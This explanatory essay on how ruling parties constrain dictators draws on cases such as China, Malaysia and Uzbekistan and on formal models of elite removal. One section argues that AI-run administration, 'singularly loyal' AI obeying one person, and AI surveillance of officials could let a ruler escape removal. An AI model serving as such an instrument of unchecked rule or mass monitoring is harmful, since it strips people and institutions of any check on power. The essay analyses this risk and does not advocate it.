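# How ruling parties restrain dictators, and whether AI would weaken that restraint

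## Ruling parties, one-man rule and the question AI raises

A dictatorship is a state whose citizens do not choose their rulers through fair and reasonably competitive elections. *How Dictatorships Work*, by the political scientists Geddes, Wright and Frantz, uses this definition and estimates that roughly 40 percent of the world's countries are dictatorships. Some dictators lead a ruling party that existed before they took power and has a fair chance of outlasting them. Such a party mostly does what its leader wants, but in a few countries its senior members have made him share decisions with a committee or retire on a schedule. In the Soviet Union, they removed the leader in 1964. China's party built up such limits after Mao Zedong died in 1976, but they have broken down under Xi Jinping, the party's leader since 2012.

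A ruler has always needed other people to govern for him, and those people can refuse. If artificial intelligence could do their work, their refusal might no longer matter. Whether this would happen depends on what party officials do for a ruler and how they have restrained him.

### The structure of a communist party-state

China is the largest communist party-state. Its Communist Party had nearly 101.29 million members at the end of 2025, according to the party's own figures, reported in *CPC membership reaches over 101 million* (Cao, 2026). They belonged to more than 5.43 million primary-level organizations, the party's local cells in villages, neighborhoods, government departments and businesses.

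Very few people sit at the top of the Chinese Communist Party. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, the party's Central Committee had 205 members in March 2026. It meets at least once a year, in sessions called plenums. Twenty-three of its members form the Politburo, and seven of those form the Politburo Standing Committee, China's top decision-making body. The general secretary leads all three. The Soviet party also had a Central Committee and a Politburo, though the Politburo was called the Presidium from 1952 to 1966.

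On paper, authority in this pyramid comes from below. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Political System in Charts* (2021), the Central Committee elects the general secretary, the Politburo and the Standing Committee. The state has its own pyramid of cabinet, ministries, governors and mayors, and the party runs alongside it at every level. A provincial party secretary outranks the governor, who always serves as a deputy secretary on the same party committee, and a city party secretary outranks the mayor. Inside a ministry, a "leading party members group" decides major matters, controls personnel assignments and answers to the party body that set it up. Discipline inspectors, who investigate party members for corruption and disloyalty, sit in on its meetings. The army also formally serves the party rather than the country, and the general secretary chairs the commission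 that commands it.

Control over jobs ties the two pyramids together. Communist parties call it the *nomenklatura*, meaning a list of names or titles. Burns (1987), in *China's Nomenklatura System*, described three parts: lists of leading positions that a party committee has the power to fill, lists of reserve candidates for those positions, and the offices and procedures for making personnel changes. After a 1984 reform, the Central Committee's own list held about 5,000 of the most senior posts in the country, and lower committees kept their own lists.

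Such a list can reach far down into an institution. In 1979 the Central Committee's list for the People's Bank of China covered its president and vice presidents, the heads and deputy heads of its bureaus, the editors of its financial magazine and the managers of two printing factories. The 1984 reform cut the bank's entries by at least 87 percent. The Central Committee kept on its list the bank's leaders, the members of its party group, the head of its political department and the head of its discipline inspectors. Most of the other posts passed to that party group.

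The nomenklatura is powerful but has never worked perfectly, and the cut was a response to overload. Burns found that Beijing could not examine thousands of cases in detail, so approval could be a formality, and local authorities sometimes announced appointments before asking for it. In 1982 the Central Committee complained that it sometimes wanted to change a local decision but found this "not convenient" once the news was out.

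A civil servant does the work of a state office, such as assessing a tax, drafting a regulation or running a hospital budget, while a party official decides who gets that office, whether its holder has followed the party's line, and what happens to him if he has not. One person often has both roles, as when a governor is also a deputy party secretary. At the very top, the party role also includes a vote on who leads, which no civil service role does. Ministers and provincial party secretaries fill many of the seats on the Central Committee, so the people who elect the leadership largely hold posts that the leadership fills.

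A "strong party" can therefore mean one that is able to carry out the leader's orders in every ministry and village, or one that is able to refuse an order or replace the leader who gave it. Political scientists call a party institutionalized when its rules and hierarchy keep working whoever leads it. Such a party could be strong in both senses, or only in the first.

### Personalization

Personalization is the shift of control over decisions, appointments and the use of force from a ruling group to one leader. Before personalization, a ruler who wants to dismiss his defense minister has to persuade most of a committee, some of whose members owe the minister favors, and he may lose. Afterwards, he can sign the order without telling the committee beforehand.

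Cambodia went through something like this under Hun Sen. In *Did Xi Jinping just become China's strongman?*, an article for the political science site Good Authority, Frantz, Wright and their colleague Andrea Kendall-Taylor describe how the Cambodian People's Party began with a significant part in decisions and slowly lost it over more than three decades, until Hun Sen held supreme power. The party still existed throughout. The article also introduces an index of personalism with eight components, most of which concern how power is divided between the leader and either his party or the security forces. Typical signs of personalism are that personal loyalty decides who gets high office, that the leader controls appointments to the party's executive committee, and that he has an armed force loyal to him alone.

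The last of these can be the most visible. *Personalization of Power and Mass Uprisings in Dictatorships* (Chin, Song and Wright, 2022) traces it in Turkmenistan. When the country became independent in 1991, its leader, Saparmurat Niyazov, had little personal hold over its Soviet-era security chiefs. Over the following years he carried out purges, gave key posts to members of his own clan and promoted personal loyalists in the former KGB. In 1999 he became president for life.

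Scholars disagree about whether one-man rule and a strong party exclude each other. Liu (2021), in *Pronoun Usage as a Measure of Power Personalization*, contrasts two views. In the older typology, a personalist dictatorship has few institutions of any kind, including a strong party, that check the ruler. The political scientist Dan Slater instead separated who makes decisions from who carries them out, using Malaysia's prime minister Mahathir Mohamad as his case. Mahathir put allies into top party and government posts, changed the rules to limit competition for the leadership, and set up new bodies that bypassed the ministries. Slater calls these moves packing, rigging and circumventing. The party, the United Malays National Organisation, remained a working organization that Mahathir could use, even though it restrained him less than before.

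Slater's view is more useful here because it treats personalization as a matter of degree and allows for a leader who personalizes power while the party continues to function. Liu cautions against treating any single tactic as necessary or sufficient evidence, since a leader who has not packed a committee may be unable to, or may have used another tactic instead.

### Who removes dictators

Popular uprisings have not been the usual way dictators fall since the Second World War, though they are the way most people picture it. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Svolik collected every case between 1946 and 2008 in which an authoritarian leader lost office by nonconstitutional means, which excludes natural deaths, elections, regular votes by a ruling body and hereditary successions. He found 316 such leaders and could clearly establish how 303 of them lost office.

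| How the leader lost office | Leaders | Share of 303 |
|---|---|---|
| Removal by regime insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratize | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Colleagues remove dictators more often than crowds do because no ruler personally commands enough force and money to govern a country. According to McGovern's *Dictators Who Dominate* (2016), he controls the people who together control the means of coercion, and those people have their own priorities. Svolik calls them the ruling coalition, the people whose combined support keeps the ruler in office. They are close to him and already hold some of the power they would need to replace him, while a crowd has to get past the soldiers first. Even the fall of Nicolae Ceaușescu in Romania in 1989, the standard example of a popular uprising, came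 after the army refused to keep using force against the population. No court can hold a dictator to his bargains, so he is restrained by the expectation that his colleagues can and will replace him if he breaks the terms on which they share power.

Svolik counts any removal by insiders as a coup, so the party colleagues who replaced Nikita Khrushchev with Leonid Brezhnev in 1964 appear in the same row as the officers who overthrew Kwame Nkrumah in Ghana two years later. Geddes and colleagues use the word only for overthrows by the military. The table therefore shows that insiders are the main danger to a dictator, but not that ruling parties are. It also counts only forced exits, so it leaves out leaders who restrained themselves because they feared being removed.

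The way autocrats lose power has also been changing. Military coups accounted for about half of autocrats' exits in the 1960s and 1970s but less than 10 percent in the decade or so to 2012, according to Good Authority's *Autocrats now more vulnerable to being ousted by revolt*. Using the same data, SBS's *Strongmen have reason to fear the street* puts the share of autocrats ousted in revolts at 4 percent during the Cold War and 12 percent after it. Chin and colleagues go further and say mass uprisings are now the most common way to topple whole dictatorial regimes. They agree, though, that elites in the military and government have historically carried out most ousters of individual leaders.

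### The argument about AI

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task over many steps, using other software as it goes, whereas a chatbot only answers questions. METR, an independent evaluator, tests agents on tasks that are mostly software work. It rates them by the length of the tasks they complete in about half of attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would take. That length was about one hour in March 2025 and has grown quickly since.

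If agents like these, or their successors, could staff a government, the result would be an AI-run administration, in which AI systems do most of the deciding, checking and reporting that officials do now. The argument that this would free a ruler from his party has three premises.

1. Officials restrain a ruler because he needs something that they can withhold.
2. AI can supply that thing.
3. The AI would answer to the ruler and not to the party.

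Therefore the restraint fails.

Premise 1 concerns politics as it already is, and it doesn't specify the "something" that officials can withhold. It could be work, such as the reports, inspections and personnel files that the center needs to know what is happening in a province. It could also be votes in the Politburo or the Central Committee, or force, meaning the readiness of commanders to obey. The choice matters for premise 2 because being able to write an inspection report does not enable a machine to cast a vote or command troops. The conclusion follows only if AI supplies the same thing that officials were able to withhold.

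Premise 3 is about who commands an AI system, meaning who sets its instructions, holds its passwords and can switch it off. In a party-state, that might be the ruler's private office, a party department or the engineers who run the machines. The premise would most clearly hold if the AI were singularly loyal, that is, built to obey one person regardless of the law or the institution he heads. If it took orders from the Central Committee instead, the committee could presumably turn it against the ruler.

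This conclusion concerns only the party's ability to restrain the ruler. The party could keep its hundred million members, its congresses and its place above the state, and go on serving as the ruler's instrument, even after its senior members had lost any means of stopping him.

A separate argument for much the same conclusion does not depend on AI replacing anybody. Removing a leader takes several people acting together, and each has to find out whether the others would join before it is safe to move. They have to talk privately, sometimes with people who may report what they hear. Rulers have long tried to break up such understandings with purges, which, McGovern argues, damage the networks of trust that a plot depends on. But purges also anger people who might strike back, which raises the risk of a coup in the short term.

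AI monitoring would give the ruler another way to achieve the same result. Systems that read officials' messages, transcribe their meetings and track their movements could detect the first signs that they were agreeing to resist him, on a scale that no secret police force would have enough people to match. Officials who knew this might never raise the subject with one another. They would keep their posts, their votes and even their troops, so the ruler would need them as much as before. Each could still refuse him, but only alone, so he could deal with them one at a time. This argument doesn't need premise 2, but it still needs a version of premise 3, because the warnings have to reach the ruler before they reach colleagues who might want to remove him.

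## What makes a ruling party institutionalized, and how rare it is

When the leader of an institutionalized ruling party dies, senior members still know who calls the next meeting and who can vote at it, and a county secretary who was in line for promotion still is. In a party that depends on one man, the leader decided all of this, and after his death nobody can be sure that the party will meet again.

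*Ruling Party Institutionalization in Autocracies* (Chen 2020) follows a long tradition in dividing institutionalization into two parts. "Organizational stability" means that people follow regular routines, written or unwritten. "Value infusion" means that members are loyal to the party as a whole and want it to last, and see it as more than a route to a job. Loyalty is harder to observe than routine, but it probably matters as much, because a written rule is easy to drop in a crisis if members don't much care about it.

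### Size, age, ideology and dominance

A party can be huge without having a leadership that works independently of the ruler. Paraguay's Colorado Party had a well-organized mass membership when General Alfredo Stroessner took power in the 1950s, but rival factions divided its leadership. *Power Concentration*, a chapter of *How Dictatorships Work* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2018), describes how Stroessner purged and reshaped the party. Its members then spied for him and turned out to support him when fellow officers challenged him.

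Ideology is no better a guide. The same chapter compares three communist parties in Asia using the index of personalism, which scores every dictatorship each year from 0 to 1. All three parties took their model of organization from the Soviet Union, but their scores differ widely from one another and over time. In Vietnam, Ho Chi Minh never concentrated much power in his own hands, though his successor Lê Duẩn later put his son in charge of the secret police and gave other relatives important posts. In North Korea, Kim Il-sung sharply increased his control in the late 1950s and again in the 1960s. China's score rose under Mao in the 1960s and fell in the 1970s.

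*All Power to the Party*, a statistical study of 262 ruling parties in 133 countries between 1940 and 2015, found that parties tend to grow stronger as they get older. But this is an average, and the Korean Workers' Party has not become independent of the Kim family in about eight decades.

Dominance is the easiest of the four to mistake for institutionalization. *All Power to the Party* uses the word to mean a party's strength relative to other powerful groups, such as the bureaucracy and the army. The Cambodian People's Party is dominant in this sense. Civil servants have to pay part of their earnings into its election funds, and the party or its allies own most of the television stations. But it has no rules that could restrain Hun Sen, who built up a bodyguard unit that answers only to him. Mexico's Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI), which governed for most of the twentieth century,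 had firm customs about succession and an effective vote-winning machine, but it was less dominant. The president and his staff made policy without much input from it.

### Most ruling parties do not outlive their first leader

Researchers long treated any ruling party in a dictatorship as a strong one. Meng (2019), in *Ruling Parties in Authoritarian Regimes*, tested this by checking whether the party survived the death or departure of the first leader who ruled through it. The test is crude, but it needs only two dates and doesn't rely on a party's own account of its rules or on an expert's impression of them.

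Meng examined whether ruling parties in dictatorships around the world from 1946 to 2008 survived the death or departure of their founding leader. Most did not, including many that earlier researchers had coded as leading single-party regimes. Guinea's party vanished soon after its founder died, while Tanzania's survived. But a coup or an invasion can destroy even a healthy party, so a party's collapse does not always prove that it was weak.

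*The Autocratic Ruling Parties Dataset*, which covers every ruling party in the world from 1940 to 2015, shows that most existed before their leader became dictator. This makes Meng's result more surprising. If more than half of ruling parties end with their first leader's rule, and dictators created fewer than half, then some of the parties that end this way must have had independent origins. However, the two datasets cover different years and may not count parties in quite the same way.

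A party that fails Meng's test by not outliving its founder probably did little to restrain him. Its senior members had good reason to expect that the party would collapse without him and that they would lose their posts, so they could hardly threaten to carry on without him.

Passing the test is much weaker evidence, since a new leader may keep the party simply because he finds it useful. According to Geddes and colleagues, Kim Il-sung faced no further challenge from inside the Korean Workers' Party by 1968, and its leadership had become a rubber stamp. The party still outlived him in 1994 and his son in 2011, passing the test twice without restraining anyone in that time.

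The test also gives each party a single, permanent result. China's Communist Party passed it in 1976, and nothing later leaders did to the party could change its result.

### Party as instrument and party as limit

Meng's test does not distinguish between a party that is strong as its leader's instrument and one that is strong enough to limit him. A party needs branches, trained staff, personnel files and obedient members to serve as his instrument, but to limit him it needs a committee whose members he did not pick, or a set date on which he must face a vote he could lose. A party can develop both kinds of strength together, but it does not necessarily do so.

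Chen's research is mostly about the party as an instrument of rule. It starts from a puzzle in Svolik's figures on how dictators fall. Popular uprisings removed only about one in nine of the dictators who were forced out, so why would a ruler who already controls the army pay for party offices in remote villages? Taiwan's Nationalist Party, the Kuomintang, had a branch in every township, while Ferdinand Marcos's party in the Philippines could barely get an order carried out beyond the presidential office.

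Chen argues that rulers build local branches when they think the main danger comes from their own population, and spend on the army when a foreign enemy claims their territory. Using data on dictators from 1950 to 2008, Chen found that rulers with institutionalized local parties stayed in office significantly longer. Chen suggests that this is because branches give the ruler information about society and make his rule seem more legitimate. AI monitoring might partly take over the job of gathering information. The finding is good evidence that local organization is valuable to a dictator, but not that it restrains him, since a ruler whom nobody can remove would also be expected to stay in office for a long time.

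*All Power to the Party* tests the distinction more directly, because it measures several kinds of strength separately. Its five indicators are how widely power is spread beyond the leader, the party's share of cabinet seats, its control of the army, how rarely its legislators switch parties, and how often they vote together. No two of these had a correlation above 0.4, though they would rise and fall together if party strength were one thing. The first indicator, which measures one-man rule, had hardly any relationship to the last two, which measure party discipline. Whether a party's legislators vote together is therefore a very poor guide to whether its leader can do as he likes.

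The results for parties that won power by revolution are similar. Their odds of having a higher level of control over the army were 7.8 times those of other ruling parties. They also seemed to hold more of the cabinet, though the evidence was weaker. But the data didn't show that their leaders dominated them any less. Guerrilla war apparently gives a party firm control of the army and ministries without giving its committees comparable control over the leader. The study included only 19 revolutionary parties, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

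Parties that a sitting dictator had created were 0.17 more personalized on a scale from 0 to 1. Part of this seemingly large difference is built into the measure. The study reversed the personalism index of Geddes and colleagues to make its scale, and one of the index's eight components is whether the dictator founded a new party.

### United parties and divided ones

A party's size and its discipline in the legislature don't enable it to restrain a leader, but its unity before the dictatorship begins may. Geddes and colleagues argue that a leader will find it harder to concentrate power if the group that brought him to office was already united, and easier if it was an alliance of factions.

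Most dictators start out weak. They need the colleagues who put them in power, and they have usually promised to consult them. But the office gives a dictator control of the treasury and appointments, which he can use to start taking back what he promised. How far he gets depends on whether he has to bargain with his colleagues as a group. He does if they belong to one disciplined organization, much as an employer has to bargain with a union. If they lead separate factions, he can bargain with them one at a time, offering each a little to side with him against another.

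When the dictator expels a faction leader, the other leaders have more to gain by seizing the victim's posts than by defending him. They may well see that they could be next, but joining a plot is very dangerous when it needs several factions that distrust one another, and even a reduced share of power inside the ruling group is better than nothing outside it. So they accept smaller and smaller shares, and the dictator ends up with most of the power while keeping most of his supporters.

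Useful party unity comes from members' career incentives. In a disciplined party, a member who attacks the party line can lose his seat or be thrown out, so he has a strong reason to act with the others. Parties that fought a long struggle before winning power tend to be disciplined, while parties that grew by offering jobs to politicians from rival groups tend not to be, because the newcomers bring their followers and quarrels with them.

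To test this argument, Geddes and colleagues measured how divided each group was before it seized power and compared this with the dictator's later personalism scores. Dictators often set their colleagues against each other, so measuring divisions later would have confused cause with result. They report that the evidence fits the argument. They also found that early gains tend to last. First dictators whose personalism scores were in the top third during their first three years stayed in office for 14.7 years on average, against 7.8 years for those in the bottom third. This does not prove that taking more power early keeps a dictator in office, since a leader who is secure for some other reason might find it easier both to take power and to stay.

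A popular, well-rooted party can still fail to restrain its leader if it divides, as happened in Zambia. The United National Independence Party had led the struggle for independence, won a fair election in 1964 and built an effective local network. Until 1967 its leader, Kenneth Kaunda, chose the party's executive committee himself. The party then held its first internal elections, which might have begun to limit his power. But Geddes and colleagues recount that the new committee split along ethnic and regional lines, and Kaunda took back control of it to contain the conflict.

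One problem with this argument is that the discipline that lets colleagues stand together against a leader also makes members obey the party line, which the leader may eventually decide himself. Unity measured before a party takes power, when the leader still needs everyone, may therefore limit him at first but help him control the party twenty years later, after he has filled the committee with his own people. Malaysia gives good reason to take this problem seriously.

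### Malaysia under Mahathir

The United Malays National Organisation (UMNO) governed Malaysia for 61 years, until it lost the 2018 election. Malaysia held elections throughout, but scholars have long classed it as a competitive authoritarian state, where the opposition can run but the ruling party makes the contest unfair. UMNO was a thoroughly institutionalized party on most definitions. It easily passes Meng's test because power moved from its first prime minister to several successors without the party falling apart.

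Slater (2003), in *Iron Cage in an Iron Fist*, nevertheless used Malaysia to argue that a highly institutionalized authoritarian organization makes it *easier* for one man to personalize power. If strong parties always restrained their leaders, one would expect roughly the opposite. The tactics Slater identified in Mahathir Mohamad, prime minister from 1981 to 2003, all relied on existing organization. A loyalist in a top party post is little use to a leader if nobody below obeys that loyalist. Hwang's *Personalized Politics* traces a similar path from UMNO's dominance over the country to Mahathir's personal dominance.

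Under the party's rules, its president chooses its candidates for parliament, appoints dozens of members to its highest council and has the last word on discipline, according to Fulcrum's *From the Fringes of Defeat*. Mahathir also made it harder to run against him, and in 1998 he had the party's constitution changed so that internal elections could be postponed for another 18 months. The party held a contested vote for its presidency in 1987 and did not hold another until 2018.

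For most of this period the president of UMNO was also prime minister, so it is hard to tell how much of his power over the party came from its rules and how much from the government jobs and contracts he could hand out. The two are easier to separate after 2018, when Zahid Hamidi became the first UMNO president to lead the party without being prime minister. Although he faced 87 criminal charges and the anti-corruption agency had frozen the bank accounts of the party's headquarters, he made himself almost impossible to remove.

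In May 2022, delegates approved a change that let the party postpone its internal elections until six months after a general election. This raised the longest possible gap between internal elections from 54 months to 66. More importantly, Zahid would choose the candidates for parliament before members could vote him out. In January 2023, after he had become deputy prime minister, delegates agreed that nobody would contest the top two posts. Within two weeks the party had expelled or suspended several well-known critics, including Khairy Jamaluddin, who had tried to unseat him in 2018.

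By then he had some help from the state. The official who registers societies found that the no-contest vote broke UMNO's constitution, and the home minister exempted the party from the law. But the change that protected him most came when he held no government office, and delegates approved it under the party's own procedures. Malaysia's government had also changed hands by the time of the no-contest vote, so the episode shows how a leader can capture a party's rules but not how a dictatorship works.

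UMNO's rules kept working the whole time, as the definition requires. They set out how members could seek a seat, whom they had to obey and what would happen if they rebelled. They did much less to determine when the president had to leave, and he could usually get them changed. A party can be institutionalized in how it governs its members but hardly at all in how it constrains its leader, and it will still rate as strong on any measure that combines the two.

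### Uzbekistan under Karimov

Islam Karimov took over the Communist Party of Uzbekistan in June 1989, when the country was still a Soviet republic. He was not an important figure in the party and had no following of his own. The heads of what Uzbeks call clans held the power. These regional networks of loyalty had spread through the party under Soviet rule and taken over its control of jobs and state firms. The clan heads backed Karimov because they did not trust each other, and one historian of the period writes that they regarded him as their puppet.

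Within about two years, Karimov got rid of a ruling party that had looked formidable. It had run the republic for decades, controlled appointments through the nomenklatura, and had no legal rivals. After hardliners in Moscow attempted a coup in August 1991, he banned the party and seized its assets, and many legislators lost their privileged access to jobs. He set up and led a successor party, but it never controlled appointments, and he personally approved candidates for the legislature from then on. He then abolished the vice presidency, which his most dangerous rival held, and arrested some of that rival's allies. Geddes and colleagues note that the other clans did not defend them.

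The clans went on supporting Karimov for years because he let them run profitable parts of the economy, such as banking and the cotton trade, but he removed them one after another. Only the strongest clan could make a threat that he believed. In 1998 he dismissed its head, Jurabekov. A few months later somebody tried to assassinate Karimov, suspicion fell on Jurabekov, and Karimov gave him his position back. The clan therefore kept its share until 2004, when Karimov dismissed Jurabekov for good.

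Karimov had advantages that few leaders of ruling parties have. The Soviet party above his own was collapsing, and Russians ran the army and the secret police in Uzbekistan, so the clans had no armed men to use against him. His success therefore does not show that a leader could abolish a ruling party in ordinary times, but it does suggest that the Uzbek party had never been institutionalized in the fuller sense. Although it had offices and lists of posts, its members were loyal first to their clans, and its authority had come from Moscow.

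*One-Man Rule in Uzbekistan* was written anonymously by a senior Uzbek official, C, about four years into Karimov's rule. C treats the new party as the old one under another name, and reports that the state was taking over its buildings one by one. When a draft constitution required the president to give up party membership, party activists warned Karimov that he would lose his political support if he left. C suspected that Karimov had put the clause there on purpose, since "the Party after all needs him more than he needs the Party."

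Karimov still needed officials. According to C, almost all the people around him came from the old Communist apparatus, and they applauded whatever he proposed. They had kept their careers but no longer had a committee where they could vote against him.

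## Why the threat of removal restrains a ruler, and when it fails

The clan heads who put Karimov in office expected a lasting share of power in Uzbekistan. When he took it back, they had nobody to appeal to. Any dictator's allies run this risk, because once he is in office, he has to give something up every year to keep his promises to them.

### Promises that nobody can enforce

Economists call this a commitment problem. The leader would gain if his allies believed his promise, but they can see that he will later do better by breaking it. *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics* (Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik, 2016), a review of mathematical work on dictatorship, contrasts this with democracies, where an independent high court can hold a government to some of its promises. A dictator and his allies could not easily create such a court, because one strong enough to punish him would hold some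 of the power they want for themselves.

The problem hurts the ruler too, since few people will take risks for a leader they expect to cheat them. *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (Myerson 2008) analyzes a leader who needs captains to fight for him whenever a rival appears but can govern without them in between. In one numerical example, the state brings in 90 a year and a rival appears about once every five years. Competing leaders end up with 30 captains each. Each captain needs 2.5 a year to make the fighting worthwhile, so wages take 75 of the 90.

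Suppose the worst the captains can do to a leader who stops paying them is stay at home the next time a rival attacks. He keeps the whole 90 a year until then, which is worth 360 to him today after allowing for the delay and the risk of losing power. If he keeps paying, his position is worth at most about 109, however many captains he has, so he would stop. The captains can foresee this, so none of them would fight for him.

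Now suppose the captains meet regularly at the leader's court and depose him at once if they learn there that he has cheated any of them. He then gains nothing by cheating, so all 30 captains can believe his promise. A leader who wants to win power may therefore be better off if his own supporters can remove him.

This argument applies best to leaders who have not yet won. It also assumes that challengers will keep appearing and that the ruler will need willing help against them. Once he feels secure, he has good reason to get rid of the court. Myerson treats Stalin and Ivan the Terrible as exceptions, whose early supporters failed to foresee how they would rule. He suggests that the secure privileges of the Soviet elite after Stalin were more typical.

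### How many allies have to defect

How strong can a ruler become before his allies can no longer threaten him? Boix and Svolik, in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*, built a model that gives an exact answer. It treats power as a single quantity that adds up to 1. The ruler holds a share λ (lambda), and a large number of locally influential people, the notables, hold the rest. Governing the country takes a share κ (kappa), which is more than half. A ruler with less than κ has to recruit allies who hold the difference:

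μ = κ − λ

In return he gives them part of the proceeds of government, which could be money, appointments or policies they want.

Suppose that governing takes 0.55 and the ruler holds 0.30. He needs allies who hold 0.25, which leaves 0.45 with notables outside his coalition. A challenger who wants to govern without the ruler needs 0.55 as well. If all the outsiders back the challenger, he has 0.45 and must win another 0.10 from the ruler's allies. Since the allies hold 0.25 between them, 40 percent of them have to defect. The general formula for this share, ρ∗ (rho), is:

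ρ∗ = (2κ − 1)/(κ − λ)

The assumption that every outsider joins the challenger favors him. If outsiders holding only 0.30 joined him, he would need all of the allies' 0.25, and a single loyal ally could save the ruler.

### The point at which allies rebel

Each ally must choose between the ruler and the challenger before he knows who will win. The ruler gives him a benefit *b*, and the challenger offers him θ (theta). If he joins a rebellion that fails, the ruler will impose a punishment *r* on him.

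| | Rebellion fails | Rebellion succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Ally supports the ruler | b | 0 |
| Ally joins the challenger | θ − r | θ |

If the allies all knew θ exactly, an ally would join the rebellion at any offer above b + r, even if he expected it to fail, and would never join at an offer below zero. Between those values, his best choice would depend on what he expected the others to do. The allies might all rebel, or they might all put up with a ruler they would rather replace, because each expects the rest to stay loyal.

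Boix and Svolik get a single answer by assuming that each ally sees the offer slightly differently. This is realistic, since people in a dictatorship have to discuss a change of leader in secret and hear about it through separate channels. Each ally then rebels if the offer, as he sees it, is above some cutoff.

An ally for whom the offer is exactly at the cutoff is indifferent between supporting the ruler and rebelling. If the rebellion fails with probability *p*, supporting the ruler gives him pb on average and rebelling gives him θ − pr. These are equal when θ = p(b + r), so that is the cutoff.

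That leaves *p*. This ally can't tell whether the offer looks better or worse to him than it does to most of his colleagues. As far as he knows, the share who will rebel is equally likely to be anything from none of them to all of them. The chance that it falls short of the required share ρ∗ is therefore just ρ∗. Replacing *p* with ρ∗ gives the cutoff:

θ = ρ∗(b + r)

When the differences in how allies see the offer are very small, this is also the offer at which a rebellion starts to succeed.

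For the same ruler with 0.30, if the benefit *b* and the punishment are both worth 1, the cutoff is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. If he stops paying his allies, *b* falls to zero and the cutoff falls to 0.4, so a challenger can win them over with half as much. The ruler could protect himself equally well by paying more or by punishing failed rebels more harshly.

The first cutoff, 0.8, is lower than the 1 that the allies already receive. Allies might therefore leave a ruler who pays them in full to join a challenger who offers less, because an ally does worst by staying loyal to a ruler who falls. In the full model this doesn't happen all the time, since allies consider a challenger's offer only in periods when the ruler has not paid.

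### The threat disappears before the need for allies does

The required share of defectors rises as the ruler gains power, because he keeps fewer allies and a challenger has fewer people to win over. In the table below, κ stays at 0.55 and *r* at 1. In the last column, the ruler has stopped paying, and the challenger's offer is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 2.

| Ruler's power (λ) | Power of the allies he needs (μ) | Share of allies who must defect (ρ∗) | Chance that a rebellion succeeds |
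|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.35 | 29% | 86% |
| 0.30 | 0.25 | 40% | 80% |
| 0.40 | 0.15 | 67% | 67% |
| 0.44 | 0.11 | 91% | 55% |
| 0.50 | 0.05 | More than all of them | 0 |
| 0.55 | 0 | He has no allies | 0 |

Governing takes at least 0.55 of the total. Once the ruler holds more than 0.45, everyone else in the country combined has too little to govern without him, but he still needs allies until he reaches 0.55 himself. Between 0.45 and 0.55, he therefore depends on people who cannot replace him.

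In general, the threat of removal ends at 1 − κ and the need for allies ends at κ. If κ, the share needed to govern, is 0.51, these points are 0.49 and 0.51, so they almost coincide. If it is 0.70, they are 0.30 and 0.70. In a country that is harder to govern, the ruler needs more allies, but they lose the ability to threaten removal sooner because a challenger would find the country equally hard to govern.

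A ruler would therefore not have to replace all his officials with AI to escape the threat of removal. In the example, AI that raised his share from 0.30 to just above 0.45 would be enough, although he would still need allies to govern.

The model's exact figures mean little, since nobody can measure a ruler's share of power to two decimal places. The model also assumes that allies can punish the ruler only by backing somebody else. In practice, allies between the two points could all refuse to work for him. Nobody would then be able to govern, and that prospect might frighten him into keeping his promises.

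### What committees and rules add

In the cases so far, the allies knew when the ruler was cheating, but often they would not. In the model, there is money to share in good times and none in a crisis, and without institutions only the ruler sees the accounts. An ally who gets nothing can't tell whether the money ran out or the ruler kept it. If the allies always accepted a crisis as an excuse, the ruler could claim one every time, so they have to threaten to rebel whenever he fails to pay.

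This is hard on a ruler who never cheats anyone. Suppose one year in five is a crisis and the ruler has 0.30 of the power. According to the table, he has an 80 percent chance of falling in each crisis, or 16 percent a year on average. He would last about six years.

A committee that meets regularly to review revenue and spending solves much of this problem, because the allies can see when a crisis is real and forgive it. They can also see when the ruler stops calling meetings or makes decisions elsewhere. A breach of procedure then becomes a warning, even if the decision was harmless.

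The ruler keeps the bargain if what he would save by cheating now is less than the chance of losing office multiplied by the value of his future in office. How much he values that future depends on his patience. In the example with a crisis every five years, he keeps the bargain without a committee if he values next year at least 36 percent as much as this year, and with a committee if he values it at least 34 percent as much. The committee lowers the threshold only slightly, so its main advantage here is that honest rulers survive bad years. If every second year is a crisis, the threshold is 56 percent without a committee and 45 percent with one, so the committee changes his behavior more.

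Neither figure matters once a rebellion cannot succeed. The chance of losing office is then zero, so even a very patient ruler has no reason to keep the bargain, with or without a committee. His allies may learn exactly how he has cheated them and still be unable to do anything about it. Boix and Svolik cite the Soviet Politburo, whose formal rules stayed essentially the same after Stalin became too strong for it to remove. They contrast it with the party that Mexico's leaders founded in 1929, when none of them could easily seize power alone.

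The effect of a ruler getting stronger is less clear while the threat of removal still exists. His allies find him harder to remove, but he also has fewer allies to share with, so he has less to gain by cheating them. Boix and Svolik acknowledge this in a footnote, though elsewhere they write as if more power for the ruler always made sharing harder. Their model firmly supports that claim only once the ruler is strong enough that the threat disappears.

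They also tested the theory on dictatorships in the second half of the twentieth century, using elected legislatures as the institution. Leaders with a legislature lasted 8.47 years on average, against 6.06 for those without one, and their risk of a coup was about an eighth as high after allowing for differences such as income. Dictators were also more likely to set up a legislature where they probably had less power. The chance each year was about 1 in 8 in a diversified economy and about 1 in 28 in a single-export economy, which one man can more easily control.

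This evidence fits the theory but does not settle much about ruling parties. A legislature has a very different role from a Politburo. Oil, perhaps the product a ruler can most easily control, showed no significant relationship with legislatures. Dictators who already felt safe from coups may also have been more willing to allow a legislature. More generally, Gehlbach and colleagues caution that the people in power in dictatorships often ignore formal institutions. About two-thirds of leadership changes in dictatorships between 1946 and 2008 broke official rules or established conventions.

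A committee may also matter because of what its members control outside it. Meng argues in *Accessing the State* that institutions constrain a leader only when they give other members of the elite access to the state, which strengthens people who might challenge him. If so, a defense minister with a seat in the Politburo restrains the leader mostly because he controls the ministry. Committee members who controlled nothing outside the committee would be well informed but unable to threaten the leader.

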